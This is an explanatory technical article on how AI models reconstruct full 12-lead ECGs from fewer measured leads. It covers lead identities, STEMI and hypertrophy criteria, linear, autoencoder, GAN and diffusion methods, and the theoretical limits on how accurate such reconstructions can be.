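# Clinical reliability of 12-lead ECGs reconstructed by AI from fewer leads, and how to validate them

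## What the 12 leads show, and why some are reconstructed

An electrocardiogram (ECG) graphs the heart's electrical activity over time, using electrodes on the skin. The standard ECG has 12 traces, called leads. Each lead is the voltage between two electrodes, or between one electrode and an average of others. Doctors use the 12 leads to diagnose heart attacks, abnormal rhythms, faults in electrical conduction and thickened heart muscle.

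A full recording takes ten electrodes, someone trained to place them and a patient who keeps still. Watches, patches and bedside monitors record fewer leads, sometimes only one. AI models can estimate the missing leads from the measured ones, and the result looks like an ordinary 12-lead ECG. Whether a doctor can diagnose from it depends on the diagnosis, because some findings appear in every lead and others only in two or three particular leads. For findings of the second kind, it matters a great deal whether the device measured those leads or a model predicted them.

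### One heartbeat on the trace

Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave is a small, rounded bump that appears as electrical activation spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as activation spreads through the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. Q is the initial dip, R is the upward spike and S is the dip after it, though many leads lack one of the three. The ST segment starts at the J point, where the QRS complex ends, and normally stays close to the baseline while all the ventricular muscle is activated. The T wave, which is broader and lower than the QRS complex, then appears as the ventricles recover electrically.

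Doctors read timing from horizontal distances on this trace: the heart rate, the PR interval (start of P to start of QRS) and the QT interval (start of QRS to end of T). They read voltage from vertical distances. At the standard scale, the paper runs at 25 mm per second and 10 mm of height represents 1 millivolt (mV), so each millimetre represents 40 milliseconds horizontally or 0.1 mV vertically. Patients can be sent for emergency treatment with an ST elevation of 1 mm, a tenth of the height of a 1 mV R wave.

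### Ten electrodes, twelve leads

*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) sets out the electrode positions and lead definitions for the American heart societies. One electrode goes on each arm and leg, and six go on the chest. V1 and V2 sit either side of the breastbone in the fourth space between the ribs. V4 sits one space lower, in line with the middle of the collarbone, and V3 lies halfway between V2 and V4. V5 and V6 continue round the left side at the level of V4, with V6 below the middle of the armpit. The right-leg electrode helps the machine reject electrical noise and is not used in any of the lead formulas.

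Write RA, LA and LL for the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg. Three of the limb leads are plain differences: I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA and III = LL − LA. The other three compare one limb with the average of the other two, so that aVR, for example, is RA − (LA + LL)/2. Three electrodes yield only two independent differences, and leads I and II therefore fix the remaining four:

- III = II − I (the left leg measured against the left arm)
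- aVR = −(I + II)/2 (the right arm against the average of left arm and left leg)
- aVL = I − II/2 (the left arm against the average of right arm and left leg)
- aVF = II − I/2 (the left leg against the average of both arms)

Suppose that at the peak of an R wave RA is −0.3 mV, LA is 0.3 mV and LL is 0.6 mV. Lead I is then 0.6 mV and lead II is 0.9 mV. The identities give 0.3 mV for III, −0.75 mV for aVR, 0.15 mV for aVL and 0.6 mV for aVF, the same values as calculating each lead directly from the electrode voltages. The identities are only arithmetic, so they hold at every instant, whether or not the heart is healthy and wherever the three electrodes are on the body.

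Each chest lead measures the difference between the voltage at its own electrode and the average voltage of the three limb electrodes, (RA + LA + LL)/3, called Wilson's central terminal. In the example this average is 0.2 mV, so a chest electrode at 1.5 mV gives a chest lead of 1.3 mV. *WCTECGdb* (Moeinzadeh, Assad and colleagues, 2020) measured the terminal's voltage in 92 hospital patients and found an amplitude between 11% and 247% of lead II's, with its own P and T waves, although textbooks have often treated it as practically zero. Every chest lead therefore also depends on the voltages at the three limb electrodes.

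According to Kligfield and colleagues, the 12-lead ECG holds eight independent pieces of information, two from the limbs and six from the chest, and no chest lead can be calculated precisely from the rest of the recording. A reconstructed chest lead is therefore always an estimate, although a missing limb lead can sometimes be calculated exactly.

### What follows for the set II, V1 and V5

One common type of model takes three leads as input. Guan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing 12-Lead ECG from 3-Lead ECG using Variational Autoencoder*, built such a model, WearECG, on leads II, V1 and V5. They chose these leads because they consider the three directions mutually perpendicular, with II covering the lower surface of the heart, V1 the right ventricle and the wall between the ventricles, and V5 the left side wall. Because the identities require both I and II, and lead I is not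 an input, the model must predict I, III, aVR, aVL and aVF as well as V2, V3, V4 and V6.

Their results show that this makes the errors for aVR and aVF larger than they need to be, though still small. The mean squared error (the average squared voltage difference from the recorded trace) was 0.00075 for lead I, 0.00061 for aVR and 0.00073 for aVF. If the predicted lead I is wrong by e, then aVR and aVF computed from it and the measured lead II are wrong by only e/2. Their mean squared error would be a quarter of lead I's, or about 0.00019, provided that all the traces share one voltage scale. The reported errors are more than three times that. If the traces do share a scale, the six limb leads in these reconstructions also cannot all be consistent with one another, as they always are in a recording from real electrodes.

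A device that records standard V1 and V5 would not have this problem. Both leads use the limb average as their reference, so the device must already have electrodes on both arms and the left leg, or their stand-ins on the torso. *True Unipolar ECG Machine for Wilson Central Terminal Measurements* (Gargiulo, 2015) reports that at least four electrodes need good contact for this reference to work properly. The device can calculate lead I exactly as LA − RA from the two arm electrodes. It can output eight leads without a model (the six limb leads plus V1 and V5), leaving only V2, V3, V4 and V6 to be estimated.

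A device without arm electrodes has to measure its chest electrodes against a different reference. Its traces are then not standard V1 and V5, so they differ from the data used to train a model on the standard leads. The published error for lead I does not show how accurate a patient's reconstructed lead would be in either case.

The same oversight affects advice on which leads to record. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*, tested all 4,094 possible subsets of the 12 leads and scored each partly by the number of electrodes it needs. They count V6 alone as needing one electrode and recommend it for prehospital use because of its "minimal setup". But recording a standard V6 also requires the limb electrodes, which provide all six limb leads.

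### Findings that depend on timing

The timing of heartbeats is visible in every lead, so a watch with one lead can detect atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the atria quiver and the beats arrive irregularly. Guan and colleagues gave an automatic classifier either one lead or the whole recorded ECG and compared the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). For atrial fibrillation, it was 0.970 with one lead and 0.977 with 12. For an abnormally slow but regular beat, it was 0.985 and 0.988. The difference was larger for findings that depend on voltage. For an acute heart attack, the AUROC was 0.687 with one lead and 0.873 with 12, and for a thickened left ventricle it was 0.581 and 0.767. With only leads II, V1 and V5, the classifier did no better on heart attacks than with one lead, at 0.679.

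A single lead is not fully reliable for timing, though. A delay between atria and ventricles lengthens the PR interval, and Guan and colleagues' figures for this delay were 0.854 with one lead and 0.928 with 12. The single-lead figure is probably lower because the P wave can be nearly flat in any given lead, which makes its start hard to locate. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,322 hospital patients in which the Kardia Band, a single-lead recorder worn on the wrist, detected only 26% of fast rhythms arising above the ventricles, excluding atrial fibrillation.

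### Findings that depend on voltage in particular leads

The most urgent of these is STEMI, a heart attack recognised by a raised ST segment in neighbouring leads. When a coronary artery closes, currents flow between the muscle that has lost its blood supply and the healthy muscle, and they raise the ST segment in leads whose positive electrode faces the damage. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues), a joint statement of the European, American and world heart organisations, gives the current thresholds. The elevation must be new and must reach the threshold at the J point in at least two neighbouring leads. It counts only if the patient has neither left ventricular hypertrophy nor left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that distorts the ST segment even without a heart attack.

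| Leads | Patient | Minimum ST elevation |
|---|---|---|
| V2 and V3 | Men under 40 | 2.5 mm (0.25 mV) |
| V2 and V3 | Men of 40 and over | 2 mm (0.20 mV) |
| V2 and V3 | Women of any age | 1.5 mm (0.15 mV) |
| All other standard leads | Everyone | 1 mm (0.10 mV) |

V2 and V3 have their own thresholds because healthy people also show some ST elevation there, men more than women, as Wagner, Macfarlane and colleagues explain in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*. A 45-year-old man with 2.2 mm of elevation in both leads meets the criterion, but he would not if both values were just 0.3 mm (0.03 mV) lower. A device that measures only II, V1 and V5 has to predict both V2 and V3.

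"Neighbouring" also has a specific meaning: next to each other in anatomical order. The chest leads run in that order from V1 to V6, but most printouts show the limb leads in a historical order. The anatomical order of the limb leads is aVL, I, inverted aVR, II, aVF, III, so lead III is a neighbour of aVF but not of aVL, regardless of the page layout.

The pattern across leads also shows where the blockage is. Wagner and colleagues describe how closure of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart, raises the ST segment in some or all of V1 to V6. If the blockage is high in the artery, the ST segment typically rises in V1 to V4, I and aVL and falls in II, III and aVF. If it is far down the artery, the ST segment stays level in V1 and aVL. Elevation confined to II, III and aVF means damage to the lower wall of the heart, and the blocked artery is either the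 right coronary or the left circumflex. More elevation in III than in II points to the right coronary.

That last comparison, between the ST segments in leads II and III, depends only on lead I. Since III = II − I, the ST segment is higher in III than in II exactly when it is below the baseline in lead I. A system that measures II and estimates I and III is therefore estimating the result of the comparison, and a small error that reverses the sign of lead I's ST deviation indicates the wrong artery.

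Other signs of a blocked artery fall outside the STEMI thresholds, and Mills and colleagues report that up to one in four patients treated as having a lesser heart attack have an acutely closed artery. One such sign, the "South African flag", is ST elevation in I, aVL and V2 with ST depression in III. Wellens syndrome appears as T waves in V2 and V3 that are deeply inverted, or that rise and then dip. None of these leads is in the set II, V1 and V5. Damage to the back of the heart is a partial exception because it can appear as ST depression in V1 to V3, but confirming it requires electrodes further round the chest (V7 to V9), which are not part of the standard 12 leads either. Older damage leaves Q waves that last at least 40 milliseconds or reach a quarter of the R wave's height, again in two neighbouring leads, so a reader needs both the timing and the voltage to be accurate.

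The ECG diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy, the thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, depends on sums of wave heights. Merck Manuals' *Criteria for ECG Diagnosis of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy* lists the two best-known rules. The Sokolow-Lyon rule adds the depth of the S wave in V1 to the height of the R wave in V5 or V6 and requires a total of at least 35 mm. An R wave of at least 11 mm in aVL also meets the rule. The Cornell rule adds the R wave in aVL to the S wave in V3 and requires a total of more than 28 mm in men or more than 20 mm in women.

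A device that records II, V1 and V5 can apply the main Sokolow-Lyon sum using only measured leads. Both terms of the Cornell sum come from predicted leads unless the device calculates aVL from its arm electrodes. A third rule, tested in *Electrocardiographic Criteria for the Diagnosis of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy*, adds the deepest S wave in any lead to the S wave in V4, so it needs all 12 leads. None of these rules is strong, even on a full recording. LITFL's *ECG criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy* describes simple voltage criteria as generally specific but insensitive, meaning they raise few false alarms but miss many cases.

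### What devices record

Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026), in *BiMa-ECGSR*, list the lead sets in common use. The last column here follows from the identities.

| Device | Leads it records | Leads left to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch | Usually I | 5 limb leads, 6 chest leads |
| Bedside or ambulatory monitor | Commonly II | 5 limb leads, 6 chest leads |
| Handheld six-lead recorder | All limb leads | 6 chest leads |
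| Hospital telemetry with five electrodes | All limb leads and one chest lead, typically V1 | 5 chest leads |
| Holter recorder or patch, worn for days | 1 to 3 channels | Depends on electrode positions |

A person wearing a smartwatch can record more leads by moving the watch to other parts of the body, but only one at a time. A handheld recorder captures all six limb leads but no chest leads. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,015 people in which the six limb leads performed poorly at detecting hypertrophy and signs of poor blood supply.

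Missing leads are reconstructed mostly for practical reasons. Diagnostic criteria, interpretation software and most AI models for ECGs are designed for 12 leads, as Lomoio and colleagues note, so reconstruction lets existing tools process recordings that they otherwise couldn't. It can also replace a lead spoiled by noise or a loose electrode in a full recording. Fixed linear formulas were used to reconstruct leads long before neural networks were. In 2007, Kligfield and colleagues judged ECGs synthesized with such formulas to be "not equivalent" to standard ECGs, advised against using them as a routine substitute, and asked that every synthesized tracing be labeled as such.

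Leads with the same name can record different signals if the electrodes are in different positions. Monitors usually have their "limb" electrodes on the torso because arms and legs move too much. Kligfield and colleagues warn that this changes the limb leads and also the chest leads, which are measured against the limb electrodes, enough to create or hide signs of an old heart attack. Chest electrodes are often misplaced. In one study that they cite, fewer than two thirds were within 1.25 inches (about 32 mm) of the correct position. A shift of 2 cm can change a diagnosis of hypertrophy or of damage to the front wall of the heart. Reconstruction is sensitive to shifts of a similar size. *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* (2025), a review of 39 works, cites a test with inputs I, II, V2 and V5 in which errors became evident once electrodes were 15 mm out of place.

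### The public datasets

Most of the research relies on a few public collections of 12-lead ECGs:

- PTB-XL, from Germany, has 21,799 ten-second recordings, about a quarter of them labelled as showing a heart attack, old or new.
- MIMIC-IV-ECG has roughly 800,000 recordings from about 160,000 patients of one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, made between 2008 and 2019 and linked to hospital records.
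- The Georgia database, also American, has 10,344 recordings.
- Chapman-Shaoxing/Ningbo, from China, has 45,152 recordings; Zhang and colleagues found that 41.8% of them carry labels for rhythm only.

In a typical experiment, researchers hide some of the leads in these complete ECGs, have the model predict them, and compare the predictions with the recorded leads. The leads given to the model come from the same electrodes, at the same moment, as the leads it has to predict, which is not the case with a watch or a patch.

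## How models estimate the missing leads

The oldest reconstruction methods multiply each measured lead by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. Neural networks calculate more complicated functions, which they learn from thousands of complete 12-lead ECGs. Training adjusts the network to minimize a chosen measure of error, called the loss. Two networks with the same structure can produce different traces if one loss is based on closeness to the recorded ECG and the other on how realistic the trace looks.

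### Linear methods

The first linear methods treat the heart's electrical activity at each instant as a single arrow, the heart vector, with components X (towards the patient's left), Y (towards the feet) and Z (towards the back). In this approximation, the voltage in any lead is V = aX + bY + cZ (Grande-Fidalgo, Calpe and colleagues, 2021, *Lead Reconstruction Using Artificial Neural Networks for Ambulatory ECG Acquisition*). The coefficients a, b and c depend on the positions of the electrodes and on the body between them and the heart.

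Gordon Dower and colleagues published coefficients for all 12 leads in 1980. According to *Comparison of Different Electrocardiography with Vectorcardiography Transformations*, they derived them from a model of the torso by Ernest Frank, whose own lead system records X, Y and Z. *Review of Processing Pathological Vectorcardiographic Records for the Detection of Heart Disease* reprints the coefficients. The row for V2 is:

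V2 = 0.044X + 0.164Y − 1.387Z

V2 depends almost entirely on Z because its electrode is on the front of the chest. The 12 rows form a matrix D with three columns, and the whole ECG is y = Dv, where v contains X, Y and Z. The Dower transform works without training recordings, but it requires Frank's electrodes, which fell out of use as the 12-lead ECG became standard. It also applies the same coefficients to every body, which causes systematic errors in patients with unusual anatomy, according to *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*.

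In 1988 Dower's group introduced EASI, which needs only four electrodes. E and S are at the bottom and top of the breastbone, and A and I are on the left and right sides of the chest. They give three leads (ES, AS and AI), and each standard lead is a weighted sum of those three. EASI tolerates misplaced electrodes fairly well. *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* cites a test in which significant errors appeared only when electrodes were 5 cm out of place, compared with 1.5 cm for a method based on leads I, II, V2 and V5.

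That second method is regression, which takes standard leads as inputs and fits the coefficients to real recordings. Let x hold the measured leads at one instant and ŷ the predicted ones. Then:

ŷ = Ax + d

With I, II, V2 and V5 as inputs, four chest leads are missing. A therefore has four rows and four columns, d holds four constants, and the whole model consists of 20 numbers. To find them, subtract each lead's average from the training recordings, then put the measured leads in a matrix X and the missing leads in a matrix Y, with one column per instant. The coefficients with the smallest total squared error are:

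A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Here XXᵀ describes how the measured leads vary with one another, and YXᵀ describes how the missing leads vary with the measured ones. XXᵀ can be inverted only if no input can be calculated from the others, so researchers use I and II but leave out III. *A lightweight piecewise linear synthesis method for standard 12-lead ECG signals* cites a comparison in which fitted coefficients gave better results than Dower's from the same Frank leads.

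Unlike neural networks, linear methods always preserve the limb-lead identities if the training recordings obey them, because the formula for A makes the coefficients for III equal to those for II minus those for I. Dower's coefficients also obey the identities. For Y, for example, they are −0.235 in lead I, 1.066 in II and 1.301 in III.

Models can work well with many different pairs of chest leads. *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* reports tests of all 15 pairs alongside leads I and II. The pair V2 and V4 did best, but 14 of the 15 pairs performed well.

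### Population and patient-specific coefficients

Researchers can fit A to recordings from many people or to a recording from one patient. Population coefficients work on a new patient immediately. Patient-specific coefficients are usually more accurate because they reflect that patient's anatomy, but someone must first record a full 12-lead ECG with all ten electrodes. Patient-specific coefficients can also work with fewer input leads. One group cited in *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* found that leads I, II and V2 were enough for patient-specific coefficients but recommended adding V5 for population coefficients.

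Grande-Fidalgo and colleagues fitted patient-specific models to 16 seconds of recording from each of seven people and tested them on the rest of the recording, up to 104 seconds. The electrodes stayed in place throughout, so the test does not show whether the models' coefficients would still work the next day. Coefficients have lasted longer in other studies, three days in one and up to six months in another, according to *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG*. But coefficients fitted while the heart is working normally may fail when its condition changes, as in a heart attack.

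Squared error also gives little weight to small waves. If a prediction is 10% too low at the peak of a 1 mV R wave, the squared error is 0.01 mV². For the same percentage error at the peak of a 0.1 mV P wave, it is only 0.0001 mV², a hundredth as much. Grande-Fidalgo and colleagues tried to correct for this by fitting separate coefficients to the P wave, but the results did not improve significantly. Replacing the weighted sum with a small, single-hidden-layer neural network did reduce the errors.

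A linear method can also use the voltages just before and after each instant. As a baseline for their neural network, Lomoio and colleagues fitted a linear filter that estimates each missing lead as a weighted sum of 101 consecutive samples from each measured lead, covering 100 milliseconds on either side of the instant being estimated. With one input lead and 11 leads to predict, the filter has 1,111 coefficients. This is a much stronger baseline than a formula that uses one instant at a time.

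### WearECG step by step

Guan and colleagues' WearECG is a variational autoencoder that estimates nine leads from II, V1 and V5. This type of network compresses its input into a probability distribution, draws a random sample from it and generates the output from that sample.

1. **Masking.** Let x be the complete ECG, a table with 12 rows (one per lead) and T columns (one per sample). Two seconds at 500 samples per second give T = 1,000. A second table of the same size, M, contains 0 for the leads II, V1 and V5 and 1 for the other nine. The input is x_masked = x ⊙ (1 − M), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This keeps the three measured leads and sets the other nine to zero.
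2. **Encoder.** Convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the time axis, turn the 12 rows into 128 and eventually 512 channels of features. They also shorten the time axis from T to a smaller number of steps, T′. The result is a compressed table h.
3. **Latent mean and variance.** Two more convolutional layers calculate μ and log σ² from h. These are the mean and the logarithm of the variance of a normal distribution, with four values of each at every one of the T′ steps. Because the network outputs the logarithm, the variance is always positive.
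4. **Sampling.** The model draws random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and calculates z = μ + σ ⊙ ε. Keeping the randomness in ε lets the training procedure work out how a small change in μ or σ would change the error.
5. **Decoder.** A second network, g, turns z into the reconstruction: x̂ = g_θ(z), where θ stands for its learned weights. It stretches the time axis back to T and outputs all 12 leads. Its attention layers let distant parts of the recording influence one another.

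The loss has two parts:

L = L_recon + β · KL

L_recon = (1/N) Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

KL = −½ Σ (1 + log σ_j² − μ_j² − σ_j²)

L_recon is the squared difference between the recorded ECG x_i and its reconstruction x̂_i, averaged over N training examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution in step 3 is from a standard normal distribution, and j indexes the latent values. KL is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. For a single latent value with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is about 0.82, which adds about 0.00008 to the loss because the weight β is 0.0001. The KL term's overall influence depends on whether the program sums or averages each term over leads and time, which is unclear from the published formulas.

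The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the recorded ECG. The KL term keeps the latent values in a regular range and does not measure closeness or realism. Different random draws of ε can give different reconstructions from the same three leads, but training compares each of them with the same recorded ECG. Any variation between draws adds to the squared error, so training steers the model away from producing a range of plausible ECGs, although variational autoencoders are often used for that purpose.

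Guan and colleagues also describe an optional perceptual loss, which compares features that a pretrained ECG network extracts from the two traces. Their reported training run used only the squared error and the KL term. They made ten passes through the training data in batches of 16 recordings, and no patient had recordings in both the training and test data.

### What other designs reward

Other networks differ from WearECG in structure, but the loss has more influence on the kind of trace they produce.

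| Design | What training minimises | What the output tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| Regression network | Squared or absolute difference from the recorded trace | Close on average |
| Variational autoencoder such as WearECG | Squared difference plus a weighted KL term | Close on average |
| Adversarial network with L1 loss | Absolute difference plus a penalty for looking artificial | A compromise between close and realistic |
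| Diffusion model, one step | Squared error in removing noise | Close on average |
| Diffusion model, several steps | Squared error in removing noise | Realistic and compatible with the measured leads |

### Networks trained only on squared or absolute error

A regression network leaves out the sampling step and the KL term. The encoder passes its result straight to the decoder, so the same input always gives the same output. Many different ECGs can share the same measured leads. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of those ECGs at each instant, and absolute error is lowest when it predicts the median, so both losses lead to shrinkage.

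Some designs add a term for the shape of the trace. Lence, Granese and colleagues (2025), in *ECGrecover*, trained a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with extra connections that carry fine detail past the compressed middle. Their loss is:

L = MSE + α · (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation (PCC) between the predicted and recorded traces, averaged over the leads, and α sets its weight. The second term rewards waves with the right shape at the right time, but it doesn't depend on scale, so a trace with every wave at half its true height would still score perfectly. Only the MSE term penalises the wrong voltage. The model also uses just 512 samples for ten seconds, or about one every 20 milliseconds, so a Q wave at the diagnostic threshold of 40 milliseconds would cover only two samples.

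ECGrecover fills the missing parts of its input with random noise, while WearECG fills them with zeros. Lence and colleagues trained ECGrecover by hiding parts of each ECG in 17 patterns, from single leads to short segments, so that one network could handle them all. *Multi-channel masked autoencoder and comprehensive evaluations for reconstructing 12-lead ECG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also presents one model that accepts any single lead.

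### State-space models

BiMa-ECGSR, the model by Lomoio and colleagues, uses state-space layers, which process the samples in order and update a running summary called the state, s. In the simplest version, the new state is s_t = P·s_(t−1) + Q·u_t and the output is R·s_t, where u_t is the input at time t and P, Q and R are learned matrices. BiMa-ECGSR uses a version called Mamba, in which some of these coefficients depend on the input, so the layer can retain a feature or let it fade. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the recording, whereas in standard attention, which compares every pair of samples, it grows with the square of the length.

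Each layer processes the trace both forwards and backwards, because the whole recording is available and a later wave can help to identify an earlier one. The model has 2.68 million parameters. Lomoio and colleagues trained it to minimise mean squared error, so it has the same training objective as other regression networks. After the model generates all 12 leads, the program replaces its versions of the measured leads with the original recordings.

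For training, Lomoio and colleagues rescaled every target lead to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so two patients whose V3 traces have the same shape but different heights have the same target. Converting a predicted V3 back to millivolts requires the standard deviation of the real V3, which is unavailable if the device did not record that lead. Unless a further step estimates it, clinicians cannot compare the predicted ST segment with a threshold in millimetres.

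### Contrastive training

Youssef and Singla (2026), in *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction*, try to use the diagnosis to reduce the uncertainty caused by differences in anatomy. The same heart vector produces different voltages on different bodies, so a network without information about the patient's anatomy has to average over the possibilities. Their model takes leads I, II and V2, predicts the other five chest leads, and is trained in two stages.

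In the first stage, an encoder turns 2.56 seconds of the three leads into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. Training gives ECGs with a shared diagnosis similar embeddings and makes the others different. For an ECG i and another ECG p with the same diagnosis, the loss is:

−log [ exp(e_i · e_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(e_i · e_j / τ) ]

Here e_i is the embedding of ECG i, scaled to length 1, the dot product e_i · e_p measures similarity, and j runs over all the other ECGs in the batch. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. The loss is low when p is much more similar to i than the other ECGs are. This stage rewards grouping ECGs by diagnosis and does not directly measure how closely a trace matches the original or how realistic it is.

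In the second stage, a separate decoder for each missing lead receives the three measured leads and the embedding. Its loss combines squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, with absolute error, which is less affected by outliers. Adding the embedding reduced the average error from 0.092 to 0.082 mV in testing.

Strictly speaking, the embedding can't reduce the uncertainty about the missing leads, although Youssef and Singla argue that it does. The encoder calculates the embedding from the same three leads that the decoder already has, and the diagnosis labels are available only during training. The embedding can still make the relationship easier for a small network to learn, which would explain the improvement. But if the encoder places a patient in the wrong diagnostic group, the decoder could add an invented finding.

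### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train together. The generator predicts the missing leads. The discriminator receives both real and reconstructed ECGs and learns to tell them apart. The generator's loss is:

L_G = L_adv + λ · mean|y − ŷ|

L_adv is high when the discriminator classifies the reconstruction as artificial. The second term, the L1 loss, is the average absolute difference between the recorded leads y and the predicted leads ŷ, and λ sets its weight.

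The adversarial term rewards realism, so any realistic ECG could satisfy it, even one that resembles another patient's. *Time Reversal Fusion for ECG Reconstruction Before and After Adversarial Fine-Tuning* likewise distinguishes generating an ECG, which need not match any particular recording, from reconstructing one, which must. The L1 term penalizes differences from the patient's recorded ECG. If the two terms conflict, a generator may add a crisp, normal-looking wave that is absent from the recording.

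*Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads* (Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the adversarial term contributes. A U-Net was trained on normal ECGs from PTB-XL to predict either seven leads from lead I or six from I and II. One version used the adversarial and L1 losses, and the other used only squared error. The discriminator examined a random patch of each ECG, for example eight leads by 800 samples (1.6 seconds), which kept it from learning too much faster than the generator. The two versions were similarly accurate on normal ECGs, with the adversarial version slightly ahead.

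Earlier GANs used different inputs. *Diagnostic Feature Reconstruction for Enhanced Single-Lead ECG Classification* describes one that predicts chest leads from lead II, after aligning the heartbeats at their R waves and converting the trace into an image. Another predicts the other 11 leads from lead I. According to Lence and colleagues, it uses a separately trained model for each missing lead. Each discriminator therefore evaluates only one predicted lead, and nothing in the training makes the predicted leads consistent with one another.

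Guan and colleagues chose a variational autoencoder partly because GANs have a reputation for unstable training. But Presacan and colleagues found that their plain U-Net was less stable than their GAN and needed a lower learning rate.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a complete ECG, x_0, picks a noise level t at random and mixes in random noise ε:

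x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level towards 0 at the highest. For reconstruction, the network receives the noisy ECG, the noise level and the clean measured leads. Some diffusion models predict the noise, ε, and minimise the squared error between its true and predicted values, as in *ECG Synthesis via Diffusion-Based State Space Augmented Transformer*, which generates ECGs from diagnosis labels. The diffusion version of BiMa-ECGSR instead predicts the clean ECG directly and minimises the squared error of that prediction.

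To reconstruct an ECG, the model starts from random noise and the measured leads. Lomoio and colleagues used 20 noise levels and set ᾱ to 0 at the highest, so the starting noise contains none of the hidden leads' signal. They compared two ways of using the same trained network.

The network estimates the clean ECG directly from the noise in one step. Because the noise contains no information about the ECG, the estimate with the lowest squared error is again the average of the ECGs that fit the measured leads. The output should therefore resemble a regression network's.

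In the six-step version, the program mixes the first estimate with a smaller amount of noise, runs the network again, and repeats this with less noise each time. Random details from the early steps persist and influence the later ones. The final trace is one of many plausible ECGs, and different starting noise would give another. It can look more realistic than an average of those ECGs but be further from the recorded trace. For reconstructions from lead II on PTB-XL, the median correlation was 0.862 with six steps, 0.903 with one step, and 0.914 with the regression version.

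Lomoio and colleagues suggest that drawing several samples from a diffusion model could show how uncertain a reconstruction is, but they did not test this. They fixed the random seed in their experiments, so the model produced one output per recording. Without a fixed seed, running the model twice on the same recording could give different ST segments in the same predicted lead.

The repeated steps in diffusion models also take time. In *Generative Reconstruction of Reduced-Lead ECG for Arrhythmia Classification*, Chacun, Akeddar and colleagues compared a GAN with a 200-step diffusion model that has state-space layers. Both models predicted only V2, V4 and V5, and the limb leads were measured or calculated exactly. The GAN took 0.18 seconds per batch of recordings, while the diffusion model took 166.56 seconds, about 925 times as long.

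## Theory: what the measured leads can determine

The measured leads determine only part of each missing lead. The size of the undetermined part depends on how electrical activity spreads from the heart to the skin and on how much hearts and bodies differ between people. Changing the network or loss function cannot remove it. A model can only fill it in with an average or a guess, and these lead to different diagnostic errors.

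### If the heart were a single dipole

The case for reconstruction rests on the heart vector used in the Dower transform. This vector fully describes the heart's electrical activity only if the heart acts as a dipole, a positive and a negative charge very close together. Presacan and colleagues list the assumptions that the dipole is tiny, stays in one place and sits in a large body that conducts evenly throughout. Under these assumptions, three leads give three equations for the vector's three unknown components, X, Y and Z.

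Let m hold the three measured voltages at one instant and v the heart vector. M is the 3 × 3 table of coefficients for the measured leads, and N is the table for the missing ones. Then:

m = Mv, so v = M⁻¹m

missing leads = Nv = NM⁻¹m

The result is exact for a perfect dipole with known coefficients, provided that M has an inverse. This requires that the directions of the three leads do not all lie in one plane. No three limb leads meet this condition, because all six limb leads lie in one plane. Leads I, II and V2 meet it, since V2 points mainly from back to front.

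Limb leads record very little of Z, the front-to-back component. If two patients have the same X and Y but their Z differs by 0.5 mV, their limb leads look almost the same, while their V2 voltages differ by 0.69 mV, using Dower's coefficient of −1.387.

Three leads that lie nearly in one plane are also a poor choice, because the inverse magnifies errors. If only one of the three contains any Z, with a coefficient of 0.1, then noise of 0.02 mV in that lead becomes an error of 0.2 mV in Z and 0.28 mV in V2.

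One lead measures only one of the three dimensions of the heart's dipole, and Presacan and colleagues call exact reconstruction from it mathematically impossible. A network can still estimate the other two dimensions because they are statistically related to the measured one in real hearts. The dipole argument rules out certainty from one lead, but it does not establish how accurate an estimate can be.

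### Local signals, body shape and posture

A real heart is too large to act as a single point, and it moves as it beats. Each chest electrode therefore also picks up signals from the muscle beneath it, which no combination of X, Y and Z reproduces. Presacan and colleagues give the example of fragmented QRS complexes, whose extra notches may show up only in particular leads.

V3 seems to contain the most information that the other leads lack. Gradowski and Buchner (2025), in *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content*, trained 25 U-Nets with different inputs and tested them on 7,061 segments from PTB, an older German collection. When the input was a single limb lead, the mean squared error was highest for V3 and lowest for V1 and V6. V3 was also the most useful chest lead to add to leads I and II. Adding any chest lead improved the reconstruction of its immediate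 neighbours most, as one would expect if they share local signals.

Squared error grows with the height of the waves, so this ranking could partly reflect taller waves in V3. Dividing the error by each lead's standard deviation (SD) corrects for this. In Presacan and colleagues' figures for normal ECGs, with I and II as inputs, the typical error in V3 was 0.135 mV, or 58% of that lead's SD. The ratio was 50% for V1 and 39% for V6, so V3 is still the hardest of the three to predict. In V4, which Gradowski and Buchner also found hard to predict, the ratio was 47%, lower than in V1.

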